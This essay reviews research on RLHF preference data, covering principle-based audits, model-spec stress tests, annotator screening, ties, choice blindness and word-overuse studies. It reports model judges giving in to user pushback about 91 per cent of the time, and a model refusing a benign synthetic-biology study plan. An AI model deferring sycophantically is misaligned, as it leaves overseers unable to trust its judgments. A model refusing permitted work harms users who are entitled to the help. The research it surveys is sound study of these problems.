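In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. One reply asks whether the user would like to know how belief in God could be good for the friend. The other asks how the user wants to persuade them. GPT-4o rated the first reply better for balance and for avoiding harm, and the second better for helpfulness and obedience, so this is a conflict. The list would have supported either choice, and the human judge chose the first.

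Between 15 and 20 per cent of pairs involved conflict, and the rest involved consensus or indifference. Only cases of indifference count as ties under the list, because a conflict requires a trade-off.

Buyl and colleagues define arbitrariness as the share of consensus pairs in which the judge preferred the response that the principles counted against. It was 28.9 per cent on HH-RLHF. On PKU-SafeRLHF it was 14.4 per cent for the general preference labels, 20.0 per cent for helpfulness and 14.0 per cent for safety. These figures exclude conflicts and ties, so they cover only pairs where the principles favoured one response.

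For the conflicts, the team measured priority. It first counted how often a judge sided with one principle, c, when it conflicted with another, d. It then gave each principle a weight w, chosen so that

σ( w_c − w_d ) ≈ the share of conflicts between c and d in which the judge sided with c.

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with principles in place of responses. If a judge sides with "avoid harm" in 70 of 100 conflicts with "be helpful", the weight for avoiding harm should be about 0.85 higher than the weight for being helpful. On HH-RLHF, no principle was favoured in all its conflicts, but the principles with the most weight in the human labels were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech were near the bottom, which is unsurprising in data collected to reduce harm.

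The last two columns below give the share of pairs of principles that a judge ranked in the opposite order from the human labels.

| Judge | Against consensus, HH-RLHF | Against consensus, PKU | Reversed priorities, HH-RLHF | Reversed priorities, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward model built on Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
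| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

On HH-RLHF, the reward model went against consensus less often than the people whose labels it was trained on. Some of their departures from consensus therefore probably followed no pattern that a model could learn, as we would expect from slips or guesses, but the rest did follow a learnable pattern.

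RLHF hardly changed the language model's priorities, which were about as far from the human ones before training as after. Buyl and colleagues conclude that transferring human priorities from a reward model to a language model is an open problem. But they tested the language model by asking it to judge pairs of responses, whereas RLHF had trained it to write them. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that audits on fixed pairs can miss choices that appear only when a model writes its own response, such as whether to refuse or ask a clarifying question.

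### Whose reading of the principles

GPT-4o almost never went against the consensus because the consensus was made up of its own verdicts. The 28.9 per cent is therefore the rate at which people disagreed with GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that even deciding whether a response "rejects cruelty" can require discretion.

Razeghi thinks that no oracle could avoid the problem. He draws on hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, to argue that a general principle doesn't determine how it applies to a particular case. Someone has to decide which facts matter, how broadly to read the principle and how much weight to give it. He describes departures from consensus as misreading or ignoring the principles, though by his own argument a worker may have read "avoid harm" differently from GPT-4o without either being wrong.

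The workers may not have read those principles, because neither dataset comes with a complete list of the principles behind its labels, and Buyl's team chose its list afterwards. A consensus can also rest on a slight difference on one principle. If one response sounds slightly less like professional advice and GPT-4o rates the two equal on the other 20 principles, the pair counts as consensus, and a worker's preference for the other response counts as arbitrary.

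The amount of conflict also depends on which principles are on the list. One of the 21 principles puts the common good before individual rights, and another puts individual liberty before collective welfare. These two will almost always conflict on any pair of responses where both apply. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles reduces indifference but probably creates more conflict, while making principles more specific can reduce conflict but create more indifference. So a developer can't expect to remove discretion just by making the list longer or more specific.

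### Stress-testing a longer document

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, is far more detailed than a list of 21 sentences. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for cases the spec still doesn't settle.

The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier work had identified in Claude's conversations. For each pair, language models wrote a user request that forced a trade-off between the two values, plus two versions in which the user leans towards one of them. One request, for example, asks for an exciting story about 14-year-old shoplifters with no moral lesson. This produced over 410,000 scenarios, including a varied subset of 300,000.

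Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible strategies, from 0 (strongly opposing the value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and placed each answer on it. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever value has the larger deviation. Most of the models differed substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

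The team then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the whole document and judged whether each answer complied. An answer failed if most of the three judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table gives results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind.

| Outcome for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among OpenAI models |
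|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some pass and some fail | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The paper's headline figure, that violations are 5 to 13 times as frequent where models disagree, is based on the last row and covers only scenarios in which all five models fail. Such scenarios were 4.6 times as common under strong disagreement among OpenAI models as in random scenarios. They made up 9.7 per cent of scenarios at the highest level of disagreement and 0.7 per cent at the lowest, a more than 13-fold difference.

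If the models give very different answers and all of them fail, the document's rules may contradict each other, leaving no answer that would pass. The team found such contradictions when reading examples. The document tells models to assume that users have good intentions, but also to avoid giving dangerous help. When a request for risky information has a plausible research use, refusing breaks the first rule and answering breaks the second.

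The scenarios more relevant to equally good answers are those in which the models' answers differ but all comply with the document. In one, a user in a dangerous area asks how to build self-defence tools. All the OpenAI models refuse to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but some add safety advice and legal alternatives while others only refuse. The document allows both kinds of answer, although a user would probably find the first much more useful.

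These results depend heavily on which models checked the answers. Any two checkers agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48 per cent while the other two flagged about 36. If an answer fails whenever at least one checker flags it, the share of scenarios in which all five models fail rises from 9.7 to 49.4 per cent at the highest level of disagreement. The checkers sometimes interpreted the document differently. For a parent who wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, o3 accepted a curriculum that omitted them, because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet flagged the omission of established science as inaccurate.

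The scenarios are also much harder than ordinary requests because the team designed them to force a trade-off. Even so, all five models passed in about three-quarters of the random scenarios.

### Why one document can produce different models

A specification affects a model through training examples, labels or scores, which someone has to produce by applying the document to particular responses. Different judges will produce similar labels if the specification clearly favours one response. Otherwise, the labels depend on who judges, or they conflict and partly cancel out. The training data then do little to settle the choice, and the model's starting tendencies or the random seed can decide it. Similarly, Llama and Gemma reward models kept different preferences after training on the same labels.

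Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that an ambiguous specification produces inconsistent training signals and leaves models more room to choose. They inferred this from finished models and did not observe the training. The five OpenAI models also differed in size and in other parts of their training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the specification.

Some differences may not come from the model's training. Claude 4 Opus refused a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. Zhang and colleagues attribute the refusal to a separate safety filter that Anthropic had added to that model. A user would see only the refusal and might think the model itself was being cautious.

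### Choosing and instructing the judges

Before labelling starts, the developer chooses who will compare the responses. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the four-part test used to screen them. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model responses, wrote answers to delicate requests, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers aimed for about 75 per cent agreement with their own flags and rankings, but made the final selection subjectively.

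Keeping the team small made it easier to train the contractors and answer their questions in a shared chat room. It also favoured people who judged as the researchers did. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions and decided the edge cases.

OpenAI also hired contractors from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. They agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the screened group, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, so screening had no obvious effect on the overall verdict. But InstructGPT was much better than GPT-3, so the result is little evidence of how either group chose between equally good answers.

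Labelling instructions can themselves introduce a preference. Contractors had to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data. In the final evaluations, they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers describe as what they really cared about. The researchers prioritised helpfulness in training because doing otherwise required difficult design decisions about when a model should refuse, which they left for later. The training labels therefore reflected a ranking of values that the researchers chose partly for convenience.

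For borderline cases, the evaluation instructions told contractors to ask themselves which response they would rather get from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you". This rule lets a judge choose between two otherwise equal answers. It presumably favours the manner of a polite service worker, though nobody measured whether it did.

InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain knowledge, and they think the reward model may have learned to favour hedging in general. If so, rewarding a value they endorsed had a side effect they didn't want. They don't report testing this by collecting labels with and without the instruction.

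Anthropic gave its workers more freedom. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that the company largely let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, hoping that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with more checking. The researchers looked at the most prolific workers, about 20 people who had produced some 80 per cent of the data at that point, and kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied. They didn't select workers by how well their labels agreed with anyone else's.

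Choosing workers by reading a few of their conversations is quicker than checking their labels. But people who write elaborately may also like elaborate answers, so this method could favour eloquence. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't compare the selected workers' labels with those of the others. It does report that the workers, who were left to their intuitions, agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63 per cent of a sample of comparisons, though this doesn't show whose judgment was better.

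Outsiders know much less about current practice. In his 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert explains that a laboratory and its data vendor agree on detailed instructions for every task that outsiders normally never see. OpenAI published the full InstructGPT instructions but later deleted them, and Lambert had to recover a copy. In his example of a typical contract, worth about $500,000, the developer throws away much of the first batches while the goals and methods are still changing. Because the instructions and labels are private, outsiders can't check whether a finished model reflects what the judges were told to prefer.

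### What happens to the ties

InstructGPT's contractors could rank responses as equal, and the interface encouraged them to do so when quality was similar, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped these ties before training the reward model. Anthropic removed every comparison in which the worker had chosen the weakest available preference. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes the Llama 3 developers, who discarded pairs with similar responses. The Qwen2 developers had a reward model pick the best and worst of several responses, which also avoids close pairs.

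Dropping ties has a measurable benefit. Chen and colleagues had a model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They took the best and worst as a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. When they added the tied pairs to ordinary direct preference optimisation, with the slightly higher-scoring translation marked as the winner, the trained model translated less well and stayed closer to the reference model. They found similar results for summarisation. The loss of quality disappeared when they used a training formula that treats a tie as a separate outcome, so the harm came from presenting ties as wins.

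Forcing a choice has a different effect from dropping ties. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) assume that people who see no difference pick at random, and prove that forced choices then make real differences in score look smaller. Their model of ties comes from the statisticians Rao and Kupper, who assumed that a judge declares a tie when the difference is too small to notice.

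To see how much the treatment of ties can matter, suppose judges compare 100 pairs in which one response uses bullets and the other plain text. They prefer bullets in 20 pairs and plain text in 10, and see no difference in 70. The last column of the table gives the factor by which ideal training at β = 0.1 multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of bullets.

| What happens to the 70 ties | Score gap in favour of bullets | Effect on the odds |
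|---|---|---|
| Judges must choose, and split evenly | 0.20 | 7 times |
| The form has a "tie" option, and the developer fits the Rao-Kupper model | 0.41 | 58 times |
| Judges must choose, and pick bullets in 42 of the 70 | 0.49 | 134 times |
| The developer drops them | 0.69 | 1,024 times |

The judges have the same opinions in every row. The first row is the 55 to 45 split from the earlier example. The third shows what happens if judges who see no difference tend to pick the more familiar format. Dropping the ties produces the largest gap, because the 70 pairs in which bullets made no difference have disappeared from the data. (Whether that gap is too large depends on the model of ties. Under a different standard model, by Davidson, the ratio of wins to losses is the right measure, and dropping ties does no harm.)

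These numbers are only an illustration, and real data on ties are scarce. Liu and colleagues used language models to label ties because they couldn't find enough human comparisons with a tie option. Removing weak preferences doesn't remove every tie. HH-RLHF still has a pair in which a user wants help with a running routine, and one response asks what kind of running interests them while the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. Ten reward models trained on the dataset gave the two responses almost the same score on average.

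### One label, and little time

Most of InstructGPT's comparisons have a label from only one contractor, and Ouyang and colleagues give cost as the reason. With a budget of 10,000 labels, a developer can cover 10,000 pairs once or 2,000 pairs five times. Covering more pairs exposes the reward model to more kinds of request, but a single label can't show whether everybody shares a preference or only 55 people in 100 do.

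To save time, OpenAI had each contractor rank four to nine responses at once. A ranking of nine gives 36 comparisons. If four of the nine responses have bullets and the contractor ranks those four highest, responses with bullets beat responses without them in 20 comparisons. The training formula averages over the comparisons for each prompt, so the prompt gets no extra weight, but the 20 results still reflect one person's taste rather than 20 independent opinions.

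Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tested how well a reward model trained on such single judgments reflects the preferences of a wider population. For each of 150 pairs, three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates when the prompt had one correct answer, and 0.57 when it had several. So the model was less reliable on prompts where equally good answers are common. The experiment doesn't show that single labels were the cause, because the researchers considered more labels too expensive to collect and so had no model trained on several human labels per pair for comparison.

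When developers do collect several opinions, they may use the disagreement to decide which judges to keep. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes screening judges by their agreement with one another and with experts. This removes careless judges and saves the developer from settling disputes, but it can also remove careful judges with unusual tastes. If seven judges in ten like bullets, and the three who prefer plain text disagree often enough to fail the screening, the remaining labels will all favor bullets. How often this happens is unknown, because measuring it would require a record of the judges whom developers rejected.

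Evidence on time pressure is even more limited. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions it but gives no measurements. Anthropic found it easier to encourage very high-quality work on the hiring platform Upwork, where it could pay by the hour, than on MTurk, which pays by the task. MTurk workers produced data much faster and supplied about 80 per cent of Anthropic's datasets.

Paying by the task gives workers a reason to judge quickly and favour whatever looks good at a glance. This could explain why workers in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, even though Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful. A link looks like evidence, and workers had to click it to find out that it was broken. But the paper doesn't give a rate for this behaviour or compare workers paid by the task with those paid hourly. Workers may also have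 been doing the job as they understood it, since Anthropic hadn't expected them to check many facts.

### Models as judges

The cheapest way to get more labels is to have a model produce them. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic used human labels only for helpfulness and had a model label harmlessness by applying written principles, which also spared people from reading harmful text.

Buyl and colleagues report that, for each comparison, Anthropic gave the model one principle chosen at random from the list, rather than having it weigh all the principles together. Suppose four principles bear on a pair of answers, with three favouring a cautious answer and one favouring a direct answer. The cautious answer will win about three times in four, a score gap of 1.1 points. If Anthropic had written the three cautious principles as one, the two answers would have tied. The priority of caution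 would then depend on how Anthropic had divided up the text, which it may have done only to make it readable.

Replacing people with a model can also change the priorities. In Buyl's audit of HH-RLHF, the three commercial models reversed 35 to 53 per cent of the human rankings of pairs of principles. They tended to put democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they reversed only 16 to 25 per cent. That dataset's helpfulness labels reversed 26 per cent of the priorities in its general labels, so changing the question made at least as much difference there as replacing people with models.

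A model judge's choices can also hide indifference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models which of two values mattered more. When the models could also answer "equal" or "depends", they did so in 48 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. With only two options, each of those answers would have looked like a preference. The questions concerned abstract values, not pairs of responses, and some models may answer "depends" by default. But a developer who requires a model to name a winner could easily be collecting choices that don't reflect a preference.

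An AI judge's picks may shape the trained model more than human picks, which partly cancel out if people lean in different directions. A single judge that slightly favours bullet points can apply that preference to every pair in the dataset. Asking it again won't expose the preference, because it will probably give the same answer. A second judge from another developer might expose it, if that judge doesn't share the preference.

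## Experiments on the people who give the feedback

Decades before RLHF, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) described a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that it had played a part when asked directly.

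A Bradley-Terry model of these choices would put the right-hand stockings about 1.4 points ahead of the left-hand ones. Hardly anyone would endorse choosing stockings by their place on a table, so this preference wasn't a value. Nisbett and Wilson suggest it came from shoppers' habit of looking around before they settle, which favours whatever they see last. The favoured position varies, though. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* cites experiments in which people choosing among pens, chairs or posters preferred the middle.

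Another experiment in the 1977 article is more relevant to familiar wording. Wilson played sequences of tones to people who were attending to something else. Later they couldn't tell the old sequences from new ones, but they liked the old ones better. If text works the same way, a judge could prefer the more typical of two answers without noticing anything familiar about it, and so couldn't mention familiarity when explaining the choice. Tones are much simpler than chatbot answers, so this result only makes typicality bias more plausible and doesn't show how strong it is.

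Nisbett and Wilson chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about their own reasons, so we can't use the results to estimate how often people are wrong in general. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that many researchers have also read too much into the stocking experiment by confusing the process of deciding, which people may be able to observe in themselves, with the psychological causes of that process. On this view, a judge who writes "this one seemed clearer" may be accurately describing a real thought without knowing what caused it.

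### Opinions formed on the spot

People also answer questions on which they have no opinion. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, and they apply sixty years of research on such answers to preference labels. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were often close to random. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change a lot when "I don't know" is an option. In a labelling task, the nearest equivalent is a button for ties.

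Other people care about something in the question but have no ready-made ranking of the options. They construct a preference as they answer, from whatever stands out at the time. In experiments, people have chosen A over B in a direct comparison and then given B the higher rating. They have also chosen differently when a treatment was described as having "90% survival" instead of "10% mortality", though the outcome is the same. One explanation is that a person has many relevant considerations and samples a few of them each time. A judge comparing two answers about sleep might think of a tired reader on Monday and of completeness on Tuesday, and so label the pair differently, even though both matter to the judge.

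Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such labels can be useful. A judge who picks A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference, and a developer can defend training on it. They object to treating answers the same way when they reflect no preference or depend on how the question is worded. They concede that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes easier than answering an abstract political question. The labels are therefore most doubtful when the responses are close in quality or the topic is contested.

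### Swapping the chosen response

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether judges notice when someone reverses their choice. Fifty people, recruited through the online platform Prolific, each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After half of their choices, they saw the chosen response alone on a new page and had to explain the choice in writing. On four trials per person, 200 in all, the page secretly showed the other response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants failed to point out 91 per cent of the swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and the rate was similar, at 87 per cent, in the original experiment, which used photographs of faces.

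One participant had chosen a response that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the rejected response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised it as specific and accurate. But most of the written reasons were not like this. Language models sorted them by content, and Wu reports a manual check of the results:

| Content of the written reason | Trials | Share |
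|---|---|---|
| Objects that this isn't the chosen response | 18 | 9% |
| Fits the response the person really chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fits the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

In about a fifth of trials, people clearly justified a response they had rejected. In a third of trials, they praised something found only in their original choice, such as further details about Columbus. They seem to have remembered what they had liked, which is hard to explain if they had no preference. We can learn very little from vague reasons such as "Good response. I like it."

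Participants could also have missed a swap through a failure of memory or attention. They had read many short texts on unfamiliar subjects, could no longer see the two responses side by side, and had no reason to expect a trick. Some may have noticed and said nothing, since it is easier for a paid worker to go along with the page. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the written reason mentioned it, and nine people who never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

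A better test of whether people had a preference would be to show them the same pair again and see whether they made the same choice. Wu leaves this to future work. Wu also doesn't break down the human results by how close the two responses were, so we don't know whether people missed more swaps on near-ties. Many of the pairs were probably close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time.

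The sample is small, and its 200 trials came from only 50 people. Thirty-nine of them missed all four of their swaps, so all 18 detections came from the other 11. Wu's confidence interval for the share of swaps missed, 86.2 to 94.2 per cent, treats the trials as independent, so it understates the uncertainty. The uncertainty would have to be far larger to change the conclusion that most swaps went unnoticed.

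An ordinary labelling platform saves the original choice and swaps nothing, so 91 per cent isn't the share of labels that are wrong. The result matters more for attempts to check labels. If a developer shows workers their past choices and asks them to explain or confirm them, they may fluently defend choices they never made. The same problem affects the test of whether judges endorse their own record, since they might endorse it just because they are told it is theirs. A researcher could control for this by giving some judges a false record and checking whether they endorse it as often as others endorse their real one.

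Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges, on 200 pairs of responses each. After a model had chosen a response and given its reasons, Wu told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six between 4.1 and 33 per cent. Unlike the human participants, the models still had their earlier answers in context. When the first answer gave no reasons, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six models almost never accepted it, with or without reasons.

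Open disagreement had a much stronger effect. When Wu told the models that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4 per cent of the time. A habit of deference seems the likelier explanation. Deferring to a user might be sensible when two responses are equally good, but these pairs weren't selected for that. Wu also reports that models accepted a false attribution more readily when their preference was weak, but "weak" here means that the model had picked the response people rejected, and a model can do that while still being sure of its choice.

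### Reversing the labels on hard pairs

To test how much unreliable labels matter, Wu reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models on the result, one built on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and the other on Gemma 2 (2 billion). Reversing a random 10 per cent of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. But the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank faster, halving when about 16 per cent of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33 per cent for the larger one.

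Reversing half of the labels at random removes all the information in them, yet the smaller reward model trained on them still tended to score longer responses higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between length and score. The judges' preferences therefore could not have produced this tendency. When Wu used such a model to pick the best of up to 64 responses, a reward model trained on the original labels scored its picks no higher than random ones. The corrupted model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more responses to pick from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the picks were steadily improving.

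Wu then reversed 30 per cent of the labels, choosing pairs by their score gap. Reversing the hardest pairs, where the gap was smallest, nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while reversing the easiest pairs, where it was largest, left the signal largely intact. The smaller model disagreed with its uncorrupted version on 40 per cent of test pairs after the hard reversals, compared with 23 per cent after the easy ones and 44 per cent after half the labels were reversed at random.

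Wu takes this as a warning, because judges are probably least reliable on hard pairs. But it also suggests that the original labels on those pairs probably followed some consistent pattern, either real differences in quality or a shared taste in style, since reversing random guesses would have done no damage. The pairs were hard for a reward model, and people may have found some of them easy. The experiment also exaggerates the damage that indifference would do, since judges who guess get only about half of their labels "wrong".

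### Asking the same person again

Ghafouri and colleagues propose to look for preferences by repeating the question at another time, in other words or in another order. They sort responses into four types:

- **Non-attitude:** the person has no preference and answers because the task requires it.
- **Constructed preference:** the person forms a preference on the spot, and it may change with the context.
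- **Measurement artifact:** the response comes from a fault in the procedure or a misunderstanding of it.
- **Genuine preference:** the response reflects the person's real values or tastes, even if these aren't fully settled.

These types don't correspond to value, habit and convenience. A habit can be as stable as a value, so it would often count as a genuine preference here.

Repeating comparisons is also a poor way to detect weak preferences. A judge who picks A 75 per cent of the time will give the same answer twice in 62.5 per cent of repeated comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for a judge who guesses. Over 20 repeats, that is an expected difference of only two or three matching answers. A judge who leans 55 to 45 will match 50.5 per cent of the time, which is almost indistinguishable from guessing. Yet a reward model can learn that lean from thousands of labels, and training can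 amplify it.

The paper's first test used PRISM, where people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. The researchers looked for cases where the same person had rated responses to near-identical prompts at least 15 points apart, and found 136 among 683 candidate pairs. In more than half of these, the responses differed, so the different scores may have been reasonable. Only 44 cases involved the same prompt, response and model. In one, a person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

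The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as an unsettled genuine preference. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were non-attitudes, which they see as support for their scheme. But they had classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which made this result very likely. They also examined only inconsistent ratings, so we can't infer from the 25 cases how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. Someone with no fixed idea of what 50 points means might rate a greeting erratically and still prefer it to a rude one every time.

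The second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. Three pairs of requests seemed to the researchers to differ only in wording:

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
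| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app, individual ratings changed a lot, but the changes nearly cancelled out. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, and collecting more ratings wouldn't remove that difference. One person rated the first reactor request 100 and the second 0. The first asks how to increase reactivity while "ignoring alarms", and the second asks how to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown. A reader might reasonably find the first more sinister, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that whether two requests are equivalent is a matter of interpretation. One researcher made these judgments on very few pairs.

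The best-known number in the paper is that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. To get it, the researchers grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person

inconsistency = variance of ratings within a theme / expected variance of as many ratings drawn at random from that person.

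They split the annotators at the median for consistency and simulated panels of five, counting a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. In the appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. If these counts cover all 150 prompts in PluriHarms, removing the less consistent half changed about 11 per cent of verdicts, and only the two counts added together come close to 18.6 per cent.

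The more consistent half also rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments. But their measure can count careful distinctions as inconsistency. Suppose a theme contains some mild requests about animal cruelty and some graphic ones. A person who rates them all 100 counts as perfectly consistent, because the ratings have no variance. Someone who gives the mild ones 40 and the graphic ones 90 counts as less consistent, and also has a lower average. The filter may therefore remove some people who have clear values and apply them more carefully. The paper leaves open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

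Inattention is a simpler explanation for much of this. If it is right, many of the inconsistent ratings were just the most convenient ones to give. The researchers reply that the inconsistencies vary with content and wording and persist among people who pass attention checks. That makes pure carelessness unlikely, but a person can pass a check and still give little thought to a greeting.

### Whether judges like "delve"

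Chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate", possibly because many of the people who judge their answers favour these words. Juzek and Ward (2024) tested this in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* They had ChatGPT-3.5 write scientific abstracts in pairs, one version with at least three words from a list of 21 and the other with none. They recruited 201 people in India and, after excluding careless participants, had 607 ratings of the relevant pairs.

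Participants showed no significant preference for the listed words overall, and if anything leaned slightly against them. When "delve" was in the first sentence, about 58 per cent chose the version without the words. In the other pairs, about 52 per cent chose the version with them, which could easily be chance. The researchers collected fewer ratings than planned. They also suspect that forcing words into a text made it worse, since a word like "surpasses" doesn't fit an abstract that makes no comparisons.

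For the follow-up in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B to find words that became more common after tuning. "Nuanced", for example, went from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. The tuned model then wrote hundreds of versions of each abstract, and the researchers picked 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version that used many of these words and one that used few. They had already removed every version with "delve" or another word from the earlier list, so the experiment doesn't test those words.

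This time Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90 per cent of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, to resemble the workers technology companies often hire. After exclusions, they had 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the version rich in the model's favoured words 52.4 per cent of the time, which Juzek and Ward report as highly significant.

The evidence is weaker than that suggests. Their main test treats every rating as independent, although the ratings came from a limited number of people and covered only 30 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for this, which gave the same estimate, 0.524, but they tested it against zero when they should have tested it against an even split, 0.5. Their figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time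 in eight.

If the preference is real, it could still matter. A 52.4 per cent preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.1 points, and at β = 0.1 ideal training would multiply the odds of the favoured version by 2.6. This figure compares two whole abstracts chosen for their extreme vocabulary, so a single word would normally have a much smaller effect.

The researchers offer several explanations for such a preference. Most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots, so young judges may prefer them out of habit. Some commentators have suggested that the judges are used to the words from their regional English, but the 2024 paper found no variety of English in which they were especially common. Alternatively, judges who are skimming may, for convenience, take sophisticated words as a sign of quality. The follow-up excluded people who answered too fast or failed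 attention checks, so it may have removed many of those most likely to do this. Comparing the excluded people's choices with those of the careful readers would help test this explanation.

Judges' tastes may also change as they get used to chatbots. In the follow-up, the preference reversed when the richer version contained "nuanced", with only 46.6 per cent choosing that version. The researchers noticed this afterwards and call for more data. But together with the dislike of "delve", it suggests that some people had come to associate these words with AI and so rejected versions that used them. Labels from before and after such a change could train models in opposite directions.

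### Confident answers

An earlier experiment, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), found that judges respond to how confident a writer sounds. The researchers told language models to answer either cautiously or with authority, and in either simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the answers, another looked for specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the text was. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked a sample of the answers.

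The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers. Complex language didn't significantly change how many factual errors they reported. Quality ratings correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53), but this doesn't show that a confident tone raised the ratings, since better answers may also sound more confident.

Judges' trust in assertive answers is unlikely to be a value, since presumably few of them would endorse a rule that excuses mistakes made in a confident voice. They may judge by tone because it is easier than checking facts. It may also be a habit from ordinary life, where confident speakers often do know more. Giving judges more time and a reference work would help to tell these two explanations apart.

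Hosking and colleagues also found early signs that training on human feedback passes this preference to models. Llama 2 13B, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. The two models also differed in size, training data and other ways, so the comparison can't show that RLHF was the cause.

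## What deployed models show

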